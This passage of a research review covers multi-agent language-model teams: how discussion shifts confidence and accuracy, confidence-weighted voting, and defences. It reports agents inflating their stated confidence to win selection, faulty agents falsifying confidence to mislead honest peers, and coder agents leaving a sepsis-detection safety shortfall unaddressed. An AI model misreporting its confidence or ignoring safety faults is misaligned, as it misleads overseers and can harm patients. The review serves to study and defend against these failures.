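| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 85.9% → 84.7% | 42.4% → 43.8% | 3.1 → 1.5 |

After discussion, Ministral reported 98.1% confidence at 14.4% accuracy. It had reported 97.9% confidence when working alone, so discussion did not create that confidence. Discussion did lower its accuracy, because an agent that held the right answer gave it up 70% of the time after reading its peers' responses. Ministral was an extreme case, and no other row shows a loss close to this.

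The gap in the last column, by contrast, narrowed for every model on both sets of questions. A user who looked for mistakes among the least confident agents would therefore have found fewer of them after a discussion.

Discussion can also make individual agents more accurate but the team less accurate. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents were right slightly more often after discussing (56.1% against 54.0%), but the team's majority answer was right less often (58.8% against 61.0%). Agents that influence each other are more likely to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote cannot correct. In a preliminary test with a Qwen model more than four times as large, teams that discussed were also less accurate than teams that didn't (58.6% against 63.0%).

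### Agreement on a wrong answer

Batra and colleagues measured how often all three agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Discussion raised this rate by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama, compared with agents reconsidering alone. But it also improved accuracy over a simple vote on the first answers by about one point for Qwen and Gemma. For Llama, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

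After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the communicating groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% of those that never communicated. Groups that began split two to one and became unanimous settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. By the twelfth round, agreement among three agents provided about as much independent support for an answer as a single agent did.

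Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks, mostly with teams of three to seven open-weight agents that discussed for up to five rounds. Average stated confidence rose by 5.5 points to 93.1% in discussions that ended with a right answer, and by 10.5 points to 89.3% in those that ended with a wrong one.

Subtracting the rises gives starting values of about 88% and 79%. The gap in confidence between right and wrong outcomes was therefore about nine points before the agents talked and only four afterward. Groups that ended up right had less room to rise, which may explain part of the narrowing. Even so, first-round confidence was a better indicator of whether the final answer would be right, and a program that keeps only the final figures discards it.

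Quick agreement is also a sign that an answer is right. When a discussion ended after one round, the answer was right 82% of the time, compared with 46% when it took longer. Part of this gap arises because agents agree quickly on easy questions. But agents that agree before reading each other's answers have at least reached them separately.

Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus, in which agents settle on an answer without checking it independently, in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the language model that listed the errors was given the outcome only for the failed discussions.

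Most of the evidence so far comes from small or older models. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used three copies of a newer model, GPT-5.5 Chat, to judge whether a text supported a claim. Ji prompted them to act as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and each could revise its verdict once after reading the others' arguments.

An agent's second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with its first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether its verdict was right. Verdicts given with 60% to 70% confidence were right 63% of the time, while those given with 90% or more were right about 58% of the time. Discussion improved discrimination slightly, raising AUROC from 0.535 to 0.606, but neither figure is much better than chance.

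The second round also brought few new arguments. The typical second-round message was very close to what the agents had already written, as measured by similarity in meaning. All three agents had the same evidence and training, so they had little to learn from each other. Ji then tried to improve the panel by rewriting the role prompts. The best rewrite gained about five points in a repeat test, but the panel got 49 of the 120 test claims wrong under every version.

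### Asking for confidence under persuasion

An agent may also encounter persistent arguments for something false, whether from a peer, a user or a web page. Psychologists have found that people who are clear about their attitudes and sure of them resist persuasion better. If asking a model for its confidence had a similar effect, a confidence prompt would help it resist such arguments in a discussion.

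Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a social media post expressed hatred. GPT-4o wrote arguments for the wrong answers, and each model read up to four of them, one at a time. After each argument, the model had to answer a separate prompt with only "yes" or "no". In the confidence condition, it also had to rate its confidence from 0 to 5.

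Asking for confidence made answers less stable in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, with some of the largest drops in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini. But Llama 3.2 3B, which abandoned its answers almost immediately when not asked for confidence, often became more stable, and so did Mistral 7B on the factual and medical questions.

The harm from the confidence rating also depended on the rest of the prompt. With no added persuasive tactic, GPT-4o-mini withstood the arguments on 84.0% of the general questions without a rating and 82.9% with one. When the system prompt gave it a tendency toward confirmation bias, it withstood them on 85.3% without a rating and 36.1% with one.

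Huang and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Stating a confidence may bring out doubts that would otherwise have had no effect on the answer.
- The number may be only loosely tied to what the model internally represents, so that writing it does nothing to strengthen the answer.
- Producing the rating may be an extra task that interferes with holding a position.

The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. The second fits Miao and Ungar's finding that a model's internal estimate of accuracy is separate from its stated confidence, but it would explain only why a rating fails to help, not why it does harm.

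The scoring adds some uncertainty. It measures the share of all questions on which a right answer became wrong, so a question the model got wrong from the start counts as resisting persuasion. If asking for a rating changed a model's initial accuracy, the score would change even if the model was just as easy to persuade.

In a follow-up on questions that had proved vulnerable to persuasion, directly telling models to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments" worked better for most of them. The table gives the share of questions on which persuasion failed.

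| Model | No instruction | No instruction, with confidence | Instruction | Instruction, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 46.0% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 27.2% | 72.1% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.1% | 21.6% | 59.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% | 19.4% | 41.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 11.4% | 39.2% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 14.4% |

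Every argument in this test supported a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. In a real discussion, the same instruction could make an agent ignore a peer that is right.

A program could still treat a fall in the confidence rating as a warning. In the conversations where a model eventually gave way, its rating started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell with each argument until the answer changed. Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring uncertainty separately from the main reply, so that asking for a rating does not weaken the answer it is meant to protect.

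### When discussion corrects mistakes

Discussion sometimes corrects a group's mistakes. In Pitre and colleagues' non-coding tasks, groups moved from a wrong majority to a right final answer in 20.7% of discussions and from a right majority to a wrong final answer in only 3.6%. Corrections outnumbered losses on every set of questions except ethical judgments, where 3.3% of discussions corrected a wrong majority and 12.3% abandoned a right one. Some of these groups could look things up, so the exchange of arguments may not explain all the corrections.

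A lone correct agent did less well. Groups adopted a correct minority answer in 5.8% of discussions and overrode one in 13.5%. As group size increased from three agents to seven, the adoption rate fell from 7.9% to 2.5% and the override rate rose from 11.4% to 17.7%.

Giving the agents relevant documents helped most, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, and assigning roles had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor made groups switch back and forth less often but did not reduce failures. The comparison favored documents because many of the questions are hard to answer from memory. Still, the documents gave the agents new information to discuss, which Ji's three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat lacked.

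Reading a debate can also help people judge claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts to judge pairs of claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic. After reading two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides, participants chose the right claim 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Hearing from a single model that argued for one claim did not improve accuracy.

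After the debate, participants who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. Most of the agents in the earlier studies did not show this link between confidence and accuracy.

Language models were less consistent as judges. The same debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

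Carro and colleagues also had panels of three or seven model judges discuss the debates. The system prompt gave some judges a true belief about the general topic and others a false one, with one side outnumbering the other by one. Some panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others used a mix of five models with different personas. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion.

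| Panel | Minority judges with a false belief who switched | Minority judges with a true belief who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 17.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven copies | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| Three varied judges | 25.8% | 18.7% |
| Seven varied judges | 27.8% | 11.1% |

When the judges were copies of the same model, discussion moved correct judges toward the error more often than it moved misinformed judges away from it. In varied panels, the opposite happened, although with three judges the change could be due to chance. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% among seven varied judges and lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% among seven copies. The varied panels included some stronger models and started out more accurate, so variety may not be the only reason they did better.

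In panels of three judges, all copies of the same model, correct judges in the minority reported slightly higher confidence than misinformed ones (81.5% against 78.7%), but they were no less likely to give in to the majority.

Requiring the judges to agree made them less accurate. In panels of three copies, 54% of minority judges changed their answer when the prompt required a consensus, compared with 25% when it didn't. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% with the requirement and barely changed without it. A developer who wants to know what doubts remain should therefore allow a discussion to end in disagreement.

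### When nobody acts on a doubt

Even if a doubt survives the discussion, some agent still has to act on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines how teams fail to act on doubts. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

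No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

The researchers gave the task to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a stronger model does not always mean a larger one.

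Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A coder working on one part may never run the whole program and so never discover that it misses patients. If it does discover the fault, it may explain it away, treat it as someone else's job or ignore it, because the fault lies outside its assigned part.

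The second point matters for any prompt that asks agents to report their doubts. One version of the experiment required every coder to report safety concerns to the manager, who then had to decide what to do. Another told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Neither closed the gap on the sepsis task, nor did having agents review each other's work, even when the prompt told reviewers to look for safety problems. A group chat helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview somewhat.

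In the more successful changes, the manager named one coder as safety lead and gave it authority to change any file in the project. This worked for three of the five models and less evenly for the other two. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager also wrote a document, before dividing up the work, that set out what safety required of the whole system. With both in place, teams of every model performed about as safely on this task as a single agent reminded of its responsibility for safety.

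These results do not measure how discussion affects stated confidence, because none of the prompts asked for a probability and the teams' choices were about priorities as well as facts. They do suggest that a well-worded doubt needs to reach an agent whose job includes resolving it. If one agent reports that nobody has tried the OpenCode plugin with the program's real services, another agent must have the task of trying it and the authority to hold back the final message until it has done so.

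## Weighting agents by the confidence they report

When no agent can check which answer is right, a program still has to choose one of the team's answers. A majority vote counts every agent equally, however unsure it is. Confidence-weighted voting weights each agent's vote by its stated confidence, so poor calibration can change the team's answer as well as misrepresent an agent's reliability.

### Adding up confidence

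For each candidate answer *y*, the program computes

score(*y*) = Σ *cᵢ*, summed over the agents *i* that answered *y*,

where *cᵢ* is the confidence of agent *i*, and it picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose three agents name the author of a book. Two give the same name at 40% confidence each, and the third gives a different name at 90%. The majority's answer scores 0.8 and the third agent's scores 0.9, so the third agent wins.

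When three agents answer a yes-or-no question, one agent cannot outvote two that agree. An agent that picks the likelier of two answers is at least 50% confident in it, so the two that agree have a combined weight of at least 1, and the third agent's weight cannot exceed 1. For example, if two agents answer "no" at 55% confidence and the third answers "yes" at 95%, "no" wins by 1.10 to 0.95.

"Yes" is the better choice there if the agents' evidence is independent. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, add log-odds instead of probabilities:

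ℓ = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

A confidence of 50% then gets a weight of 0, 55% gets 0.20 and 95% gets 2.94. "Yes" wins by 2.94 to 0.40, and the difference of 2.54 corresponds to a 93% chance that "yes" is right.

In a debate with visible scores, the model itself decides how much a peer's 90% should count, and no formula controls that decision.

### Three agents at 70%

Suppose three agents all answer "yes" to the same question, each with 70% confidence. If their evidence is independent, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand, each report multiplies the odds of "yes" by 7/3. The combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If two of the agents copied the first, the team has only one piece of evidence, and the probability is still 70%.

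| Assumption about the three agents | Justified confidence in "yes" |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence, even odds beforehand | 93% |
| Partly shared evidence, combined log-odds multiplied by 0.65 | 84% |
| Two agents copied the first | 70% |
| Independent evidence, but "yes" was already 70% likely | 70% |

In the last case, an agent that reports 70% has found no evidence that changes the starting odds, so three such reports add no evidence either.

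The weight of 0.65 is the median that Elahi and colleagues fitted across 120 settings of two-agent debates on questions with known answers. A weight of 1 would mean that the agents' evidence was independent, and the fitted weight was below 1 in 118 of the settings. When the confidence came from the models' own reports, applying the discount lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of one version of their method from 0.112 to 0.063 without changing any answers. Three agents could need a different discount.

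Averaging the three reports gives 70%, but Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging calibrated forecasts does not in general produce a calibrated forecast. In the earlier example of two independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, their average confidence when they agree is 70%, but they are right 84% of the time. Each agent's 70% is accurate given its own evidence, but averaging doesn't account for the two agents having more evidence together than either has alone.

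### When confidence should improve a debate

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best theoretical case for sharing confidence. It models an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. In ordinary debate, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it reads, including its own. Choi and colleagues had already proved that such a debate does not change the average belief in the right answer.

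Zhu and colleagues change one step, so that an answer given with confidence *w* adds *w* to the count instead of 1. Their theorem says that the average belief in the right answer then rises from round to round, provided that

E[*w* × right] / E[*w*] ≥ Pr(right),

where "right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the inequality is strict at least some of the time. The left side is the share of all the confidence that falls on right answers. It has to be at least as large as the share of answers that are right.

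Suppose five identical agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, which gives each a 60% belief in the right answer. The table shows their average belief in the right answer after one round.

| Confidence on right answers | Confidence on wrong answers | Average belief after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 60.0% |
| 80% | 50% | 64.0% |
| 95% | 92% | 60.3% |
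| 50% | 80% | 55.9% |

The theorem therefore depends more on discrimination than on calibration. Weighting gains nothing when agents report 90% every time, but it can still help when agents are far too confident, provided they are a little less confident when they are wrong. The gain may be tiny. The three-point gap in the third row is wider than most of the gaps Bertalanič and Fortuna measured after discussion.

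The proof has a small flaw because it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages. If confidence is barely higher on right answers and varies much more on them, the average belief can fall slightly even though the condition is met. The conclusion should still hold when the gap in confidence is clear.

A bigger limitation is that real models don't update by adding counts. They may ignore a peer's stated confidence or overreact to it. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train two small models, first to state calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 and then to use the confidence of others. On a set of hard questions, the first stage raised the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's score before training was close to chance (0.5),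 so its confidence would have met the theorem's condition only weakly, if at all.

The next table shows the accuracy of five-agent teams, averaged over six sets of questions. For a "diverse start", the program drew ten initial answers and began the debate with the five that differed most from one another.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
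| Debate after confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Diverse start, training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Diverse start, training with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The last two rows are the fairest test of confidence because both teams had a diverse start and training in how to combine answers. Confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The confidence-trained version's gain over ordinary debate is larger, but part of it comes from other effects of the training. These figures don't measure the effect of a prompt alone.

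### Turning confidence on and off

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, ran the same debates with and without confidence scores, which each agent gave as a number from 0 to 100 beside its answer. GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Microsoft's Phi-4. The two agents first answered separately, then took turns for two rounds.

The agents saw corrected versions of each other's confidence numbers, not the raw ones. Before the debates, the researchers collected answers to separate questions and fitted a curve that converted stated confidence into observed accuracy. A program then used this curve to correct every number during the debate. The table shows each agent's own accuracy in the final round, with the result without confidence before the arrow and the result with corrected stated confidence after it.

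| Questions | GPT-4o-mini, facing Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini, facing Phi-4 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGSM, long calculations | 61.9% → 64.4% | 62.5% → 63.5% | 65.5% → 71.8% | 69.0% → 73.8% |
| Big-Bench Hard, reasoning | 74.0% → 76.8% | 69.3% → 75.0% | 75.7% → 77.8% | 71.9% → 75.5% |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 79.8% → 81.0% | 76.7% → 83.1% | 80.6% → 83.0% | 80.4% → 83.8% |
| MATH, competition problems | 70.6% → 72.5% | 68.0% → 73.2% | 74.8% → 76.6% | 77.1% → 78.4% |

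All 16 figures rose, by 3.3 points on average. They are better evidence that the debate improved than the team's accuracy is, because the rule for choosing the team's answer also changed. When the two agents disagreed, the program chose between their answers at random in the runs without confidence, but took the more confident agent's answer in the runs with it. That change alone could raise the team's score.

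On MMLU, the agent that corrected the other had higher average confidence in the first round, which also fits the idea that confidence guided the corrections. On questions where Phi-4 corrected GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4's initial confidence averaged 81.0 and GPT-4o-mini's averaged 71.6. On questions where GPT-4o-mini corrected Phi-4, the averages were 72.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 68.0 for Phi-4.

A cruder correction was less useful. It sorted stated confidence into a few groups and gave each group its observed accuracy. On BigGSM, the team with Phi-4 scored 67.5% with this correction and 69.3% without confidence. Phi-4 alone scored 76.0%, higher than any of the debates.

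A later study by Elahi and colleagues did not find the same benefit. It compared Lin and Hooi's method with ordinary debate, using pairs of open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and one round of interaction. The two methods scored within one point of each other on all five question sets. On four of the sets, which covered yes-or-no reading questions, political stance and hate speech, both did about 3 to 8 points worse than the best single agent. On the fifth, a college-level part of MMLU, both did about 4 points better than the best single agent. Ambiguous tasks can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because Lin and Hooi found gains of up to 6.4 points on MMLU.

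Elahi and colleagues had more success using confidence to decide which answers to accept. Their program kept an agent's original answer unless the debate had raised its confidence by more than a fitted threshold, then combined the two agents' log-odds. When users accepted only the team's more confident answers, accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was typically about 2 points higher than with a debate held only when the agents disagreed. Overall accuracy stayed close to that of the best single agent.

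In trained systems, an agent can learn to depend on the confidence another agent reports. When Fan and colleagues hid it from the second agent, accuracy fell. Prompted agents may barely react to it. When Prasad and Nguyen showed debaters each other's confidence, the debaters' own confidence hardly changed.

These experiments measured accuracy, agreement and the quality of the confidence scores. None varied the wording of a calibration instruction to see whether it changed a safety outcome, such as the number of harmful actions a team took. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, comes closer by trying to limit wrong actions. After each round, a program looks up similar past debates with known outcomes and calculates a cautious estimate of the chance that the current answer is right. The team acts only if that estimate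 exceeds a threshold chosen by the user, and otherwise a human takes over. This safeguard does not require the agents to report their own confidence accurately.

### When the more confident model is usually wrong

The debate theorem assumes identical agents. Teams often combine different models, and a 90% from one may mean less than a 70% from another.

In *MARGIN*, Armstrong (2026) studied a pool of 18 models. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks, the models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. When one model in a pair had solved a task and the other had not, the more confident model was the correct one less than half the time.

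This can happen even if no model is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose that model A is right 60% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, while model B is right 30% of the time and always reports 95%. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on 54% of tasks. B is always more confident, but it is the right one in only 22% of those cases. Weighting by confidence therefore favors the weaker model, even though neither model's own confidence violates the theorem's condition.

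MARGIN corrects for this with a record of each model's past answers. It divides confidence into three equal bands and tracks, for each model and band, how often the model was right and how confident it was on average. The correction is the ratio of the two:

corrected confidence = stated confidence × (accuracy in the band / average confidence in the band).

If a model's reported confidence in the top band averages 90% but it is right 60% of the time there, its next report of 90% counts as 60%. In the example above, model A's 70% would become 60% and model B's 95% would become 30%. Choosing the model with the higher adjusted confidence would then be right in 78% of the cases where exactly one model has solved the task.

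The program updates its averages after each answer, giving the newest result a weight of 4%, so it relies mostly on the last 25 or so answers in that band. When a band has few answers, the program relies more on the model's record in the other bands. These adjustments matter when the tasks change. After a switch from one set of programming tasks to another, MARGIN's corrected confidence had a lower ECE than that of five other methods that learned from the same feedback.

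Weighting votes by corrected rather than uncorrected confidence raised the share of tasks on which the team chose a working program by 4.3 and 14.0 percentage points on two of three programming benchmarks. Armstrong counted two programs as the same answer only if their code matched exactly. Different models seldom write identical code, so the team probably often chose the program from the single most confident model, and misleading confidence does the most harm in that case.

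MARGIN requires feedback on whether each model's answer was right, including the answers the team did not use. Running tests can provide that feedback for code, but for research reports or medical advice it may not be available for months, if at all.

### Equal votes with different meanings

A developer who distrusts the confidence that agents report can instead use the share of agents that agree. That share means something different if the agents communicated before they voted.

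In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared teams that answered independently with teams that communicated in four ways, including open debate and a chain in which each agent passed its answer to the next. On school mathematics problems, independent agents were right more often than their vote share suggested. Wrong calculations can produce many different numbers, so if three of five agents give the same number and the other two give different ones, the shared number is probably right even though its vote share is only 60%.

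On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, agents in a chain were right less often than their vote share suggested. An early agent can pass a misconception to the others, so when three agents give the same answer, two of them may have copied the first one's mistake.

The CAGE-CAL method estimates which agents tend to fail on the same questions, using information about which agents communicated with each other, which run on related models and which gave the same answer. For each question, it also uses a second run in which the same agents answered without communicating. A small neural network, trained on questions with known answers, compares the two runs and estimates the chance that the team is right.

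| Source of the team's confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.180 | 0.728 |
| Vote share, corrected on questions with known answers | 0.070 | 0.726 |
| A judge model that reads the answers | 0.238 | 0.706 |
| The same judge, told how the agents communicated | 0.236 | 0.713 |
| CAGE-CAL without the second run | 0.070 | 0.813 |
| Full CAGE-CAL | 0.056 | 0.836 |

A simple correction of the vote share accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. It could not improve discrimination because it could not distinguish an independent majority from one formed through copying. CAGE-CAL could make that distinction, and it reached an AUROC of 0.822 on ways of communicating that were absent from its training data.

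Telling the judge model how the agents had communicated made almost no difference, so mentioning in a prompt that agreement might come from copying is not enough. The second run may matter less than the method's name suggests, since adding it raised AUROC by only 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the rest of the gain over the simpler version came from other changes. A developer could probably skip the second run and keep most of the benefit, but would still need questions with known answers.

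### False reports of confidence

The agents discussed so far may have been wrong about their confidence, but none had a reason to misstate it. A compromised or malfunctioning agent can report any confidence value, and the damage depends on how the program uses that value.

If the program adds up confidence, a false 100% counts for 1 vote, and two honest agents that agree at 60% outvote it. If the program picks the most confident answer, the false report always wins or ties. Adding log-odds is the best method for honest, independent agents, but it gives a report of 99.9% as much weight as eight agents at 70%, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. This method therefore needs an upper limit on the confidence any one agent can report.

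Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested teams of seven agents in which at least one sent unreliable answers with falsified confidence. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different recipients. In one method, agents weighted messages by the sender's reported confidence, while in the other, each receiver ignored those reports and scored the content itself. The table gives the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after they communicated, in networks where every agent could reach every other.

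| Strong agents and questions | Faulty agents | Sender reports confidence | Receiver scores content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 1 of 7 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Qwen3-4B, five sets of mostly commonsense questions | 1 of 7 | 53% → 38% | 53% → 56% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 1 of 7 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, HMMT-25 | 3 of 7 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

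In the first three rows, two of the other agents were weaker models that made honest mistakes. The last row shows that even a strong model can be misled. GPT-5.6-sol solved every problem in this mathematics competition when working alone, but abandoned nearly all of those answers when the method relied on the senders' reports.

These results apply to one earlier method of using reported confidence, and a method that simply added up votes might have lost less. But they show that using the confidence an untrusted agent reports can be worse than using none.

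### Confidence as a bid for selection

An agent can also have a reason to exaggerate its confidence even when it isn't faulty or under attack. Suppose a coordinator has room for two documents and takes them from the two most confident agents. If an agent gains from being chosen, it can improve its chances by reporting higher confidence.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether payoffs change the confidence agents report. Six agents, running on two Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places on 200 web-search tasks. The researchers fixed each agent's document, evidence and original confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different announced payoffs.

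| Announced payoff | Change in average confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Reward for being chosen | +21.8 points | 95.8% |
| Reward for being chosen, plus a score for accurate confidence | +7.0 points | 51.6% |

The accuracy score, based on squared error, would encourage honest reports if it were the only reward. It fails here because being chosen is all or nothing, while a small exaggeration barely lowers the score. An agent that is 70% confident but must report 76% to be chosen loses only 0.06², or 0.0036 points, on average by exaggerating. Any larger reward for being chosen makes that worthwhile. With a reward of 0.1 points, exaggerating by up to 31 percentage points could be worthwhile.

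Better calibration does not remove the incentive. In another test, a calibration procedure first cut the Brier score of the agents' beliefs from 0.414 to 0.198. Under the same two rewards, the coordinator, relying on the agents' reports, still made the selection that the calibrated beliefs supported on only 2.5% of tasks. The procedure also weakened the beliefs' discrimination, lowering their score for ranking documents from 0.453 to 0.364.

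The agents' instructions in this experiment specified payoffs, which most agents' prompts do not. A developer could create a similar incentive by accident, for example by telling agents that the program will use only the most confident answer, or by rewarding them during training for being selected.

### Letting the receiver judge

One remedy is for each agent to ignore the confidence that senders report and score their answers itself. In the method that Lee and colleagues propose, each agent writes an answer and scores its correctness from 0 to 1, then scores the answers it receives in the same way. Among those that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to the number of faulty neighbors that the developer expects. It then revises its answer using the remaining answers it received, and the process repeats.

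A sender can't raise its score by claiming to be certain, but the method requires the receiver to recognize a good answer. An overconfident receiver will give low scores to messages that could have corrected it and discard them. Claims about finished work are a particular worry because the judges Advani tested could not reliably tell real success from false success.

The developer also needs an upper limit on how many faulty agents can be connected to any one agent. The network needs enough links that honest agents still hear from one another after they discard messages. Finally, the scoring requires extra model calls. For *n* agents and *T* rounds, the method uses *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls, so seven agents that communicated for six rounds needed 91, compared with 7 for a single round of independent answers.

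### Keeping a track record

A program can instead weight each agent by its past performance. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score that starts at, for example, 0.5. After each question, the program updates it:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

The reward runs from −1 for a bad team answer to 1 for a good one, the contribution measures how much the agent influenced that answer, and η is the learning rate. With η at 0.2, an agent that contributed half of a completely wrong answer would fall from 0.50 to 0.45.

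The researchers tested teams in which three of the five agents were trying to mislead the others, so a majority vote offered little protection. On school mathematics problems, credibility scores raised the accuracy of a team of Qwen2.5-7B agents from 65% to 75.5%. Most other combinations of model and task also improved, though one Mistral 7B team lost 7 points on open-ended research questions.

The method requires a reward for every answer, a judge that can identify what each agent contributed, and a coordinator that nobody has compromised. The agents in these tests had only 3 to 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini graded the team's answers. A track record also can't protect a team from an agent that behaves well until an important question arrives.

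Armstrong points out that a single credibility score may hide useful differences. An agent could be reliable when it reports 60% confidence and far too confident when it reports 95%, so MARGIN keeps a separate record for each band of confidence. Armstrong also warns against lowering an agent's score faster after failures than raising it after successes. If failures count twice as much as successes, an agent that is right 70% of the time will settle at an estimated accuracy of about 54%.

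### Scoring with audits

A third remedy is meant to make honest reporting the most rewarding choice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues first subtract whatever an agent gains from being chosen. They then check a random sample of the documents against the truth, including some that the coordinator rejected, and reward agents for accurate confidence. Each check counts for more when checks are rare, so the average reward stays the same.

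The full method credits an agent if its chosen document proves useful and charges it for the agent it displaced. Suppose two agents report 90% and 80%, and a third believes its own document has a 60% chance of being useful. To take one of the two places, the third would have to report more than 80%. It would then be charged 0.8 for displacing the second agent and expect a credit of only 0.6, so exaggerating would lose it 0.2 on average. The charge works as in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

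The researchers tested this with real models, which could look up the expected payoff of each possible report but made the final choice themselves.

| Payment rule | Average gap between report and belief | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy only | 32.5 points | 75.3% | 0% |
| Gain from selection subtracted | 0.7 points | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Full method | 1.4 points | 0.8% | 85.5% |

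Subtracting the gain from selection accounted for most of the effect, and the simpler rule reproduced the selection that honest reports would produce more often than the full method did. The full method did better when agents could estimate their payoffs only roughly. In a simulation with moderate errors in those estimates, 11.2% of reports changed the selection under the full method, compared with 18.6% under the simpler rule.

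Both rules require the developer to know exactly what an agent gains from being chosen. A 5% error in that figure reduced the share of honest selections to 46.5% with the full method and about 15% with the simpler one. The documents must also have verifiable outcomes, and the agents must not collude or know in advance which documents will be checked. Rare checks save money but make individual payments erratic. With six agents, each with a 10% chance of being checked, more than half of the tasks involved no check.
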